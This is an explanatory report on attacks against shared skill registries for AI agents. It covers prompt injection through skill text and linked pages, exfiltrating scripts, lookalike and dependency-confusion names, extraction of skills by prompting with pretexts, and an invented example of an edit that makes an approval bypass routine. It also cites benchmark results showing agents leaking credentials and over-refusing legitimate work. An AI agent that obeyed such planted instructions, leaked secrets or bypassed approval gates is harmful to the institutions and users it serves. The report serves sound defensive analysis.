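# Poisoning and compromise of shared skill registries for AI agents

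## What are agent skills, and what do institutions keep in their registries?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads to do a particular task. An AI agent is a language model that a program has connected to a computer so that it can read and write files, run commands and call online services, working through many steps with little supervision. The model's training covers public software in depth but not the internal practices of any one company. A skill supplies those practices, such as the steps for releasing a new version of a payments service or the rules for handling customer data in a log file.

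Organisations share skills through registries, which are catalogues where people or agents find and install them. Some registries are public and take contributions from almost anyone, while others belong to a single institution. Registries pose a security problem because agents act on a skill's directions. A person who can change a skill's file can change what every agent that loads it does, and a person who can only read it still learns how the institution carries out the task. Most measurements come from public registries, whose contents outsiders can download and count. There is less evidence about private registries, though *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes one at the internet company Yahoo in some detail.

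Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the agent skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now looks after the standard.

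### The skill folder and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory containing at least a SKILL.md file, which opens with a short header of labelled fields followed by ordinary text. Only two fields are required: a name of at most 64 characters, and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. The text below the header can take any form, though the specification recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases. The directory may also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

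Agents load skills in stages, a design that Anthropic calls progressive disclosure, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Engineers measure this limit, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words), and every token that a skill takes up leaves one fewer for the task itself. At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, at roughly 100 tokens each. It loads the body of SKILL.md only when the model judges that a request matches the description, and the specification recommends keeping that body under 5,000 tokens. Scripts and reference files stay on disk until the task needs them. For a collection of 87 skills, the size of Yahoo's, the names and descriptions would take about 8,700 tokens, whereas loading every body at the recommended maximum would take 435,000.

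Anthropic's developer documentation illustrates the sequence with a skill for handling PDF files. At startup, the skill's one-line description is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. When a user asks for a summary of a PDF, the model matches the request to the description and issues a command that reads SKILL.md into its context. That file points to a further guide on filling in forms, but the agent doesn't read the guide because the user hasn't asked for a form, and it then extracts the text. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the company's original account of the format, describes a Python script in the same skill that extracts the form fields from a PDF. The agent can run the script without loading its code, so only the output enters its context.

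In this sequence, the language model judges whether a skill applies from a name and description written by the skill's author. Li and colleagues write this judgement as a function r(q, m), which takes a user's request q and the skill's name and description m, and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 if it does not. Nothing checks that the skill's body matches its description. When a skill runs a script, the agent acts on the result without having seen the code that produced it.

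### Skills, tools and plugins

In everyday use the words "skill", "tool" and "plugin" blur together, which is unfortunate, because they expose an institution to different things.

A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as searching the web or writing a file. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of skills for language-model agents, compares the difference between a tool and a skill to that between a system call and a library routine. It defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that maps what the agent has observed and done to its next action, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which other programs call the skill. The skill files in circulation are less formal than this definition, and most of the tuple in a SKILL.md is prose for the model to interpret. The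 description serves as C and the body as π, but the format has no field for T and includes little of R beyond a name.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, standardises how applications discover and call tools. Before it, connecting M applications to N tools could take as many as M × N custom integrations; now any compliant application can use the tools on any compliant server. An MCP server declares its operations with typed parameters, which limits what a call can express. Bakal points out that these declarations cover which tools exist and how to call them, but not when to use one, why the organisation prefers it to another, or which rules apply. People put this missing knowledge in skills. A skill often directs the agent to call several MCP tools in a set order.

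Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a plugin as one directory that a user installs whole. It may contain skills, MCP servers, additional agents, hooks (commands that run automatically when some event occurs), executables and default settings. An engineer who installs a plugin for its skills may therefore also install hooks, executables and other components. A skill saved in a personal folder works without a plugin, but Anthropic recommends plugins for sharing a setup with teammates or publishing versioned releases, because users can install a plugin with one command and get updates from the catalogue that lists it.

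ChatGPT plugins shared little with these beyond the name. According to Li and colleagues, they ran on their providers' servers, could do only what a typed manifest listed, and had to be reviewed before publication. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Agent skills dropped those constraints so that anyone who can write instructions can package a procedure.

### Public and private registries

Public registries include ClawHub, which serves the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, and the general catalogues SkillsMP and skills.sh. Authors publish packages there or link to a code repository, and users search the listings and install what they want. Each listing has a description and information about its source. ClawHub also shows version histories, download counts, stars and summaries of security scans.

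The size of skill registries is hard to state as one number. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files. That total presumably includes many copies of the same skill. They also crawled 85,130 skills from ClawHub, the registry that the ClawHavoc campaign of malicious uploads had hit in February 2026, though ClawHub may hold more. Nobody could read that many skills, and a user choosing one has to rely on its listing.

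A private registry can be much simpler. Anthropic's training lesson *Skills as institutional knowledge* describes two ways to set one up. An organisation can keep the skill folders in its code repository, where engineers receive them along with the code, or host a plugin marketplace. The lesson's example is a skill that applies a company's API security standard (an API is the interface through which programs call one another). Its four rules are to use a particular form of authentication, validate incoming data, keep an audit record of every change, and leave personal data out of logs. The agent loads these rules whenever someone creates or changes an external-facing endpoint. The lesson calls such a skill a control, "though an advisory one", because it makes the agent likely to follow the policy but does not force it to.

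Some skills in a private registry are less specific to its owner. *Building skills for AI agents* (2026), by engineers at the software company Red Hat, separates skills that make up for weaknesses in current models, such as a routine for fetching logs, from skills that encode workflows and institutional knowledge. Red Hat expects the first kind to become obsolete as models improve. A deployment checklist or an incident playbook lasts longer, because it records what experienced staff know to check, in what order and why. An encoded procedure is an institution's way of doing something, written as a skill for agents to follow. These procedures distinguish a private registry from a small copy of a public one.

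The file format and the staged loading carry over unchanged from public registries to private ones. The scale and the open submissions do not.

### Yahoo's collection

Yahoo employs about 2,000 engineers across businesses that include mail, finance, sports and advertising. Before the project that Bakal led, its working knowledge was scattered across code repositories, wikis, runbooks and catalogues of security controls, and much of it was in people's heads. Engineers who asked an AI assistant to deploy a service got generic advice that they had to correct repeatedly. The project team rewrote this material as 87 skills, 79 for the whole organisation and eight for particular teams, and kept them in a single repository. The skills fall into nine categories, covering areas such as first-day onboarding, the company's two cloud providers, building and deploying software, monitoring and incident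 response, security and compliance, and code development. Another group is for managing the collection itself, including writing new skills.

Each skill states its purpose in a sentence, sets out the steps, names the commands and platforms they rely on, and cites the internal source it encodes. It also lists the words and error messages that should cause it to load. For the security skills, these triggers include the exact identifiers of Yahoo's security controls, so an engineer who pastes in a line from a scan report gets the right procedure without knowing its name. Some skills end with a validator, a deterministic script that checks whether the agent's action met a stated rule.

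The skills also refer to one another, so a short request can start a long procedure. In Bakal's example, an engineer asks the assistant to deploy a new service to the company's cloud environment in the Yahoo way. The agent first loads the authentication skill, which covers signing in to the cloud through Yahoo's own identity system. That skill leads to one for provisioning a project, the container in the cloud that will hold the service's resources. Next, the agent sets up a workload identity, which lets the service prove to other services what it is without borrowing an employee's login. The agent then deploys the service and hardens it by applying the controls in Yahoo's security baseline. Every skill that creates a cloud resource must lead to a matching hardening skill, and reviewers enforce this rule when someone proposes a change.

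The agent follows this workflow one skill at a time. At each step it reads the current skill, finds the name of the next and loads it, using an inventory of the collection to help it plan. No single file contains the whole workflow, which Bakal counts as an advantage because there is no master document to fall out of date. The wording of each skill therefore helps determine which one the agent reads next. Together, the linked skills record an access pattern, meaning the accounts, credentials, systems and order of steps by which a task reaches a protected resource.

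Yahoo ships the collection as a plugin through an internal marketplace and automatically imports it into a second AI coding assistant that the company supports, so one repository feeds two products. At the time of a survey in May 2026, the plugin had 238 active installations, equal to about 12% of engineers. The 40 active users who responded reported saving a mean of 2.6 hours a week. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the figure is self-reported, the team that built the system designed the survey, and half of those users had received a better underlying model in the same period. For the registry's security, it may matter more that people had begun to rely on the plugin, as 64% said they would meaningfully miss it if it went away.

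Yahoo kept a single repository, but engineers installed the plugin once and then fell behind the current version, some by a month or more, and Yahoo couldn't tell which versions were in use. (According to Anthropic's lesson, Claude Code leaves automatic updates off by default for a marketplace that an organisation hosts itself.) Other business units had meanwhile begun to publish their own plugins on overlapping subjects. In one case, a question about a build system went to another team's generic skill, and the engineer received the wrong guidance. The company had already outgrown Bakal's design, which assumed one registry with one set of loading rules.

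### Rights, prompt injection and the supply chain

A skill has no account or password of its own. Yang and colleagues explain that when a skill's instructions call for a command, the agent runs it with the agent's own privileges. On an engineer's laptop, the agent may have nearly the same privileges as the engineer, including access to the same files, network and signed-in sessions. To complete Yahoo's deployment chain, an agent must already be able to create projects and identities and put a service into operation, directly or through the engineer it works for. The skill directs how the agent uses these privileges but doesn't add to them.

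Skill authors can declare a narrower set of actions. The optional allowed-tools field lists the tools a skill may use without asking for permission, but the specification marks the field as experimental and does not require products to enforce it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code checks the field when authorising an action, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. In their notation, A is the set of all actions open to the agent, and D is the subset that a skill declares.

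A skill's limits come from the environment around the agent, which varies even within one company's products. According to Anthropic's documentation, skills used through its API run in a container with no network access and cannot install new software. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code has since gained modes that isolate it from files and the network, but users have to switch them on. Any claim about whether skills are safe is therefore incomplete unless it includes where they run.

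Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In the familiar case, the text sits in something the agent has opened as data, such as a web page or an email, and the model mistakes it for a command. Databases once had a similar weakness, and Li and colleagues use the comparison to explain why skills are hard to protect. A parameterised database query sends the command and the user's data through separate channels, so the database can never mistake one for the other, whereas a language model receives everything as text in a single stream. A defender can at least assume that an email should contain no instructions for the agent, but can't assume this of a skill, because a skill consists of instructions.

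A skill's scripts carry the same risks as any other program. Harmful content in a skill can therefore be in either the text the agent reads or the code it runs. Yang and colleagues call these the instruction channel and the code channel.

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a supplier's component, or with the service that delivers it, and the victim installs the result in the normal course of work. Programmers have faced this risk for years, because most applications depend on packages from public registries such as npm and PyPI, which depend on further packages in turn. A skill is another such component, and it may bring in others when a script installs a package or an instruction sends the agent to a web page. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if its external dependencies change, and advises users to treat skills like software they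 install. An institution that writes all its own skills doesn't rely on outside skill authors, but it still depends on whatever those skills fetch, and on the repository, the marketplace and the employee accounts through which they reach its agents.

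## Why does an encoded procedure become a target?

Bakal's discussion of the limitations of Yahoo's design includes three sentences on registry security. Bakal warns that skills recording deployment procedures, access patterns or compliance workarounds become "high-value targets" if an attacker gets into the registry. (A compliance workaround is an exception to a control or an unofficial way around it, which staff write down because they use it.) Bakal thinks the rules embedded in the skills partly reduce the danger, and leaves a full threat model to later work. The reduction may be small, because the rules and the validators that check them are in the same repository as the steps they govern. Someone who can change the steps can probably change the rules too.

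A skill's value to an attacker depends on what it records and whether the attacker can read it, change it or make it unavailable.

### Deployment procedures

Bakal gives an example skill for releasing a service to production. The agent checks that the service appears in the company's catalogue, that its tests have passed and that the change calendar allows a release. It then sends 5% of traffic to the new version, watches errors and delays for ten minutes, and switches the remaining traffic over. The file also lists the role the agent needs, the hours for releases (weekdays, 09:00 to 16:00 UTC), the class of services that need a person's approval, and the tools and validators involved.

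Someone who reads this file learns how new code reaches customers and what can block it. An intruder who already controls an engineer's account would know when a release looks normal and how long the company watches a new version before trusting it.

Changing the file is worth more to an attacker, because the edit lets them use the agent's rights to put code into production without having those rights themselves. The edit might remove a check, loosen a threshold or change where the agent gets the software it releases.

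The effect of removing a skill depends on what the agent does next. Bakal expects an agent with no matching skill to use its general knowledge, and considers the organisation no worse off than before it had skills. That seems right for a skill nobody has written yet, but not for one that other skills depend on. If one of Yahoo's hardening skills disappeared, the agent might create a cloud resource and leave it exposed. A missing rollback skill would do the most harm during an outage, when engineers have the least time to work out the steps.

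### Access patterns and leaked credentials

An access pattern can help an intruder inside a network even if it contains no password. Without the pattern, they often have to find out by trial and error which account reaches which system, and security teams look for failed attempts.

An attacker who alters an access pattern may obtain a credential that the file never contained. For example, the altered sign-in step could direct the agent to a page that the attacker controls. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle credentials when someone tries to deceive them, suggests that this would often work. In its directed setting, where the task calls for the agent to authenticate, models leaked sensitive information in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. They leaked less when they worked autonomously, but they also refused more legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%,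 while its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. A sign-in step in a skill resembles the directed setting, so the higher leak rates are probably the better guide, though the benchmark tested deceptive requests, not altered skills.

If the access pattern disappears, staff lose the approved way in. Some will wait for a repair, but others may borrow a colleague's login or use an administrator's account, which leaves the institution with weaker control than before.

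Skill authors are supposed to leave the credential itself out of the file, but they don't always. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace in February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, ran the 3,156 suspect skills in an isolated environment stocked with fake keys, and manually examined the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Malicious authors built 83 of these, and the other 437 leaked through carelessness.

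Chen and colleagues found 1,371 issues in carelessly written skills. In 107 of them, the developer had written a credential straight into the files. Debugging output was a more common cause, accounting for 1,007. Developers add print statements to check that a script works, then forget to remove them. In ordinary software the output appears on a screen or in a log, but an agent's software feeds it into the model's context, where anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve it. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that gave access to the user's account.

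The 3.1% figure comes from a public marketplace and may not hold for a private registry. Staff who write only for colleagues may take less care, or their employer may give them better tools for storing secrets. The debugging fault should also occur in private registries, because it comes from the way agents handle a script's output.

Software that writes skills can make the same mistake. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe their company's commercial service, Zep Agent Skills, which turns records of completed agent work into new skills. One threat they list is that a skill could contain a name, credential or private web address copied from those records.

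### Compliance workarounds

Organisations make exceptions to their controls, often for good reasons. An engineer may need to release a fix during an outage when nobody is awake to give the usual second approval. Bakal's design allows official exceptions through a "conditional bypass", where a skill requires a person's approval only when the risk passes a set threshold. Staff may also write unofficial exceptions into a skill, because without them it would not match how the work gets done.

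An attacker who reads a written workaround learns which control the organisation does not always apply, and under what conditions it makes exceptions. This is hard to discover from outside. A thief could also use the file for extortion, because it may embarrass its owner and a regulator could treat it as evidence that staff bypassed a rule.

An attacker who can edit the workaround can make it apply to more cases, for instance by raising the threshold below which no approval is needed. The organisation has already built a way around the control, so the attacker does not have to break it.

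Removing a workaround has a less certain effect. It might even improve compliance on an ordinary day, but it could prevent staff from acting in an emergency. An attacker who wanted to cause disruption would therefore remove the workaround shortly before or during an outage.

### What changes when a runbook becomes a skill

A runbook is a written procedure for the people who operate a system. Even before agents had skills, a thief could learn from a stolen runbook, and a falsified one could mislead its readers.

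A skill usually discloses more than a runbook, however. Bakal describes a runbook as prose that mentions tools loosely or not at all, since an experienced operator can fill the gaps. An agent can't, so a skill's author spells out the tools, their parameters, how to authenticate, which team owns the skill and which services depend on the result. Bakal also advises authors to replace references to other documents with summaries in the file, so neither the agent nor someone who steals the file has to look for those documents.

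An agent may act on a skill within seconds of reading it, whereas a person reading a runbook generally decides what to do first. According to Li and colleagues, agents treat a skill's text as having the authority of the operator, the party that sets the agent up. The user approves the skill once, when enabling it, and that approval then covers what the skill directs later. Chalef and colleagues note that agents often carry out such procedures using tools that change data, send messages or move money.

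One edit to a skill also reaches far more people than an edit to a wiki page, because the skill can take effect in every session that has it, while a false page misleads only those who look it up. Engineers at Yahoo do not call skills by name, so they may not know which file shaped the agent's behaviour. Yahoo's slow updates would delay a malicious edit as well as a correction, but an institution that sped up its updates would lose this protection.

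The loss of human judgement is harder to measure. Bakal observes that organisations designed approval gates and access lists for people, who are also restrained by judgement, social norms and professional accountability, and that agents lack these implicit constraints. An engineer who had released the same service fifty times would probably ask why today's instructions left out the second approver. An agent has no memory of those releases unless someone supplies it. Models do refuse some requests, as *CredLeakBench* found, but general caution does little to replace knowledge of how a particular company works.

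The person using the agent may not notice either. In Yahoo's survey, 67% of active users agreed that the plugin often brought up company requirements they hadn't thought to ask about. This is a benefit, but someone who relies on an agent to supply the rules may struggle to notice when one is missing.

### An invented example: releasing a payments service

The company, the skill and every name in this example are invented. The company's engineers use the skill to release new versions of its payments service. The table lists the skill's seven lines, what each reveals to a reader and what each authorises an agent to do.

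| Line | Text of the skill | What it discloses | What it authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use this skill for any request to deploy, release or roll back the payments service. | Little | Use of this procedure for every payments release |
| 2 | Check that all automated tests passed for this version. | Little | Nothing; it is a limit |
| 3 | Fetch the release key from the credential store PayVault, entry "payments-release". | Where the key is and what it is called | Taking the key |
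| 4 | Ask two members of the Payments Approvers group to approve, and wait for both. | Whose accounts are worth stealing | Nothing; it is a limit |
| 5 | During a declared major incident, if the second approver does not answer within 15 minutes, use the entry "payments-emergency", which needs one approval. | A route past the second approver, and when it opens | Release with one approval |
| 6 | Release the version, then run the script that confirms an approval is on record. | What the final check looks for | The release itself |
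| 7 | Report each use of the emergency entry to the risk team by the end of the week. | How long misuse may go unnoticed | Nothing; it is a limit |

Line 5 only gives the agent the organisation's permission to use access that already exists. A thief who only reads the skill doesn't get a key, but learns where to find two, whom to impersonate, and which key needs less help to use.

Suppose someone with editing rights deletes the first five words of line 5, "During a declared major incident". The remaining text looks like a sensible rule for when approvers are slow. Approvers in meetings often take more than 15 minutes to answer, so agents start using the emergency entry for ordinary releases. The key works because the company created it for releases with one approval. The script in line 6 passes because it finds an approval on record. At the end of the week, the risk team receives a list of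 emergency releases, all of them legitimate work, and may conclude that the approvers are too slow.

The exception is now routine. An attacker who deceives one approver or steals their account can release malicious code, and the release will look like the others on the list. The edit added no code, web address or unfamiliar command that a reviewer might have noticed. The edit would fail if PayVault itself required the number of an open incident, because the condition would then no longer depend on the skill's wording.

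### Extracting a skill by asking the agent

A user can sometimes read a skill without access to the registry. Once an agent loads a skill, the text is in its context, and the user may be able to get the agent to repeat it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, tested whether a user who can talk to an agent but can't open its files could extract its skills. They installed ten popular public skills in the OpenCode agent and tried to recover the full SKILL.md of one of them. Their 120 prompts ranged from plain requests to ones with a pretext, such as a claim to be an administrator. They sent each prompt up to three times to each of five models and kept the best result. Plain requests recovered the exact text in 48% of cases on average, and adding a call for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 72%. Exact matches understate the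 loss, since a close paraphrase reveals the same procedure. When a model scored the answers against the original, it rated plain requests as exposing about 91% of the content. The target was a public skill with no added instruction to protect it, so these figures show how readily agents repeat a skill by default.

In *SEEK*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 40 skills that came with eight platforms offering agents for scientific research. They began the study after a routine request to reproduce a science agent's results returned three executable files and 2,768 characters of internal instructions. All eight platforms disclosed at least one skill, and four disclosed every skill tested in response to a single direct request. The evidence is stronger for the five open-source platforms, because the researchers could compare the answers with the original text. For the three closed platforms,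 they relied mainly on whether the agent gave consistent answers in separate conversations, although consistent answers could in principle be wrong.

Defences helped in both studies. The strongest protective instruction that Wang and colleagues tried stopped exact copying, but the models still revealed much of the substance in other words. A filter that compared each answer with the protected text, by wording and by meaning, removed more. A separate screening model caught all 120 attack prompts and let through 120 harmless ones, although it was tested only on prompts from the researchers' own collection. Gui and colleagues added a confidentiality policy to one platform, and it defeated their three simpler methods. An attacking agent that learned from each reply, with up to 20 attempts per skill, still extracted one skill out of six. A defender has to stop every attempt, and making more attempts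 takes little effort.

These results matter to an institution when people can talk to an agent but have no right to see its skills. Such people include customers of a support agent, contractors, and staff from other departments. An engineer who has installed Yahoo's plugin already has the files and doesn't need to extract them.

### Are written procedures safer because people can review them?

Encoding a procedure also helps defenders, because nobody can inspect a procedure that exists only in people's heads. A senior engineer who skips a check may teach the habit to every newcomer without any reviewer seeing it. If the procedure is in a file, reviewers can look at its history, and a security team can correct it once for everyone.

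Yahoo's experience supports this. Every change to a skill must pass a review against 24 criteria, including correct steps and complete citations. In the collection's first 57 days, the team dealt with all 26 user reports of missing or faulty guidance. Chalef and colleagues go further in making changes reversible. Their service keeps every version of a skill unaltered, links each one to the evidence behind it and lets a reviewer restore an earlier version.

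The argument is persuasive for honest mistakes but weaker against an attacker. A security team can correct every agent with one change, but an intruder could misdirect them all the same way. Whether the argument holds against an attacker therefore depends on how good the review is. Yahoo's review has a weak point because the tool that scores each proposed change is itself a skill in the collection, so an attacker who altered that skill could weaken the review of all the others.

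Reviewers also need a stated rule to compare a change with, and authors often don't write one. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) studied 2,303 context files from 1,925 code repositories. A context file is similar to a skill in that it gives a coding agent standing instructions, though only for one project. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of cases and implementation details in 70.8%. Bakal, citing this study, reports that only 14.5% specified security or governance constraints. That figure comes from context files, and an institution that sets out to record its rules, as Yahoo did, can do better. The study also found that the files are hard to read and grow through frequent small additions. A reviewer who sees many such changes could easily approve the five-word deletion in the payments example.

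A central correction also fixes only the copies that receive it. Chen and colleagues reported the leaks they found, and many developers removed the credentials from their repositories. But the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies made by other people, because the deletion did not carry over to them. Private registries have a similar problem with out-of-date installations, like those at Yahoo.

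Correcting a file also does not undo its disclosure. An organisation can cancel and replace a leaked credential, often within minutes, but a stolen procedure stays useful until the organisation changes how it releases software or grants exceptions.

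## Who can attack a registry, and by what routes?

Five kinds of attacker can affect the skills in a registry: an outsider who publishes there, someone who takes over a maintainer's account, an insider who can approve changes, someone who controls the registry itself, and someone who controls a package or web page that a skill relies on. They differ in how many skills they can alter and whether a reviewer sees the change.

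According to Li and colleagues, users of the skill format trust that a skill's description matches its behaviour, that the files on disk are the ones they approved, and that one approval at installation can cover every later use. Some attackers exploit these assumptions, while others exploit an institution's assumptions about its own staff and systems.

### Outside publishers

An outside publisher writes a skill, choosing its name, description, instructions and scripts, and waits for people to install it. At the time of ClawHavoc, an uploader to ClawHub needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Li and colleagues add that no marketplace ties a publisher to a verified identity, so a banned publisher can presumably return under another name.

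A malicious publisher can't edit anyone else's skill or force anyone to install theirs, so they rely on people believing the description. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint files with a mandatory backup step, whose script sent the user's presentation to an outside server. Backing up a file sounds like good practice, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer who looked at the text and the code separately could approve both. A publisher may not even need a script. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, records a demonstration from January 2026 in which security researchers hid a malicious prompt in an OpenClaw skill and shared it through the public registry.

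A publisher without a reputation can exploit someone else's by choosing a lookalike name, such as OWASP's example of "gogle-workspace" for "google-workspace". They may also inflate download counts or write a description that makes agents prefer the skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes two related tricks. In namespace squatting, the attacker claims a name that a well-known organisation is likely to want before the organisation claims it. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public skill with the same name as a private one, so that the software fetching the skill picks the public one. OWASP instead uses "dependency confusion" to mean poisoning a package that a skill depends on.

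Dependency confusion, as Bhardwaj uses the term, gives an outsider a way into an institution that writes all its own skills. It works only if the institution's software searches public catalogues as well as its own and the attacker knows the name of an internal skill. The name may not be hard to learn, since agents readily repeated their skills to researchers who asked.

### Stolen accounts

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can alter skills that people already use. Li and colleagues explain that users approve a skill's identity rather than a specific version of its contents, so an altered skill keeps the original's approval. The malicious version arrives as a routine update, so the attacker doesn't need to trick anyone with a false name. OWASP notes that OpenClaw can load changed skills while an agent is running, so the malicious version may take effect without a restart.

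Someone who steals an account can edit only what its owner could edit. If the registry requires a second person to approve changes, the thief also needs another account or a careless reviewer. There is less direct evidence of account theft for skills than for software packages. Li and colleagues find more evidence for lookalike names in skill registries, and for stolen accounts they cite the long record of such attacks on npm and PyPI. A thief using an employee's login looks like an employee, so the method should also work against private registries.

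### Insiders

An insider with merge rights can accept proposed changes into the main copy of a repository. They can make any edit that a thief using the same account could make, and they can hide it better because they know which rules their colleagues rarely check and can give a believable reason for the edit. Bhardwaj considers insiders the hardest attackers to detect because their access is legitimate.

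Staff with editing rights normally can't make a malicious change anonymously, because the repository records who approved it. They also can't make it alone if the institution requires two reviewers, though a colleague who trusts them may approve it without reading closely. Such an attack violates the assumption that people with editing rights use them on the institution's behalf. Li and colleagues don't include this assumption among the three they list, which concern a user's trust in a skill rather than an employer's trust in its staff.

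Some insiders may be able to attack without merge rights in the registry. According to OWASP, OpenClaw gives a skill in the current project's folder precedence over one that the platform manages or supplies. Anyone who can add a file to that folder can therefore override the approved skill with their own. An audit of the registry would find nothing wrong, because the approved skill there is unchanged.

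### Control of the registry

Someone with administrative control of a registry can change any skill in it. They can also promote a malicious entry, withhold a fix or deliver an old version with a known fault. If they change a skill after review, between the repository and the agents, reviewers may never see the change, and agents will receive different files from the ones reviewers approved.

Bhardwaj assumes this attacker can't forge a digital signature without the author's key. That limit helps only if authors sign their skills and the agents' software checks the signatures. The attacker also can't affect installed copies until they update.

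A private registry has fewer people in this position, but each has more influence over the institution's work. They probably include the administrators of the code host and the internal plugin marketplace. Someone who controlled Yahoo's repository, for example, could affect both of the company's AI coding products.

### Dependencies and linked pages

An attacker can change something a skill fetches without changing the skill itself. Li and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration in which the security firm SafeDep used a Python script that named a package without fixing its version. A reviewer who checks such a script finds nothing wrong, because no malicious code exists yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version of the package, and the script installs it the next time it runs.

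Invented dependency names give an attacker a similar opening. A language model that helps to write a skill may name a plausible-sounding package that does not exist. An attacker who notices can register the name and supply the package, without compromising an account or deceiving a user. Li and colleagues cite another security firm, Aikido Security, which found skills with instructions for agents to run commands from nonexistent packages. Attackers later registered those names. An institution can create this weakness in its own registry if its staff use AI assistants to write skills and nobody checks that each package exists.

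A web page that a skill cites can deliver harmful instructions, much as a package can deliver harmful code. In June 2026, researchers at the company Air Security submitted a skill to a community repository and, after its reviewers accepted the skill, advertised it on Instagram. The skill's files contained nothing malicious, but they sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. The researchers added harmful instructions to that page after the skill had passed review and gained users. Li and colleagues report that this gave them control of more than 26,000 agents, and that every scanner they applied to the skill found nothing. The researchers had written this skill, but the owner of a page cited by a legitimate skill could do the same.

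Air Security also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, referred to outside instructions that could change without warning. There is no comparable count for private registries. The owner of a page or package can't edit the skill's own files and has to wait until an agent fetches the altered material. They rely on an assumption that the reviewed files contain everything the agent will follow. Bakal's advice to replace references with summaries would close this route for linked pages. (Software that writes skills from records of past work has another outside source, the records themselves.)

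### The four phases of a skill's life

Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into creation, distribution, deployment and execution, and group 19 attack scenarios by the phase in which each begins.

Six scenarios begin at creation, when the author writes the skill. In five, the author includes hostile instructions, adds a malicious script, tells the agent to download code later, leaves a dependency's version unpinned, or names a package that does not exist. In the sixth, a user relies on declared tool limits that the product does not enforce.

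Distribution covers publication and updates. Its five scenarios are lookalike names, inflated rankings, hijacked repositories, harmful changes after installation, and copies that survive a skill's removal from the marketplace. Deployment has one scenario, which Li and colleagues call the consent gap. The user's single approval covers everything the agent can do, not just the actions the skill declares.

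The other seven scenarios begin at execution, when the agent follows the skill. The agent may read hostile text from outside, or the skill may lead it to reveal credentials, environment variables (settings that often hold passwords) or source code. A skill can also alter the files that guide the agent in later sessions, change the agent's configuration, or pass instructions to other agents. When an author revises a skill, it is distributed again, and the approval that existing users gave the earlier version still applies.

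Li and colleagues attribute seven of the 19 scenarios to the skill specification, six to choices made by individual products, and six to the way registries distribute skills. An institution with a private registry can deal with most of the distribution scenarios itself because it makes its own distribution rules, but it inherits the seven specification scenarios when it uses the file format. Li and colleagues see no available solution for two scenarios, hostile instructions written into SKILL.md and copies that remain after a takedown.

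The attacker in this taxonomy wants an agent to act against the user whose environment it runs in. The attacker may publish skills, steal accounts, and control packages or pages. The taxonomy does not include insiders or attackers who take over a whole registry.

### A formal attacker model

Bhardwaj defines a supply chain as SC = (𝒜, ℛ, 𝒟, ℰ), where 𝒜 is a set of authors, ℛ is a set of registries, 𝒟 is a set of developers or agents who install skills, and ℰ is a set of environments where the skills run. A skill in transit is a message m = (name, ver, payload, caps), which contains the skill's name, its version, its code and configuration, and the capabilities it declares.

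Bhardwaj's model adapts the work of Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who analysed security protocols by assuming that the attacker controls the network. The attacker accumulates knowledge and can perform six operations: intercept, inject, modify or drop messages, forge a skill whose real capabilities exceed its declared ones, and alter registry entries. Intercepting, modifying and dropping match the harms an encoded procedure can suffer, since they let the attacker read it, change it or make it unavailable.

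Bhardwaj then argues that this attacker is maximal, meaning that they can reproduce the observable effects of any other attacker in the model. The proof is by induction on the other attacker's steps. Suppose that this attacker already knows at least as much as a rival. Whatever the rival does next, whether reading a message, replacing one or changing a registry entry, one of the six operations has the same effect, so this attacker still knows at least as much afterwards. If the proof holds, a defence that withstands this attacker also withstands every other attacker in the model.

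However, the proof covers only attackers whose actions are on its list, and the list varies within the paper. Bhardwaj's introduction gives five operations, but two of them, "decompose" and "replay", are missing from the formal definition. The paper's model of the supply chain also has no component for a web page that a skill tells the agent to read, so someone who controlled such a page, as Air Security did, would seem to fall outside it.

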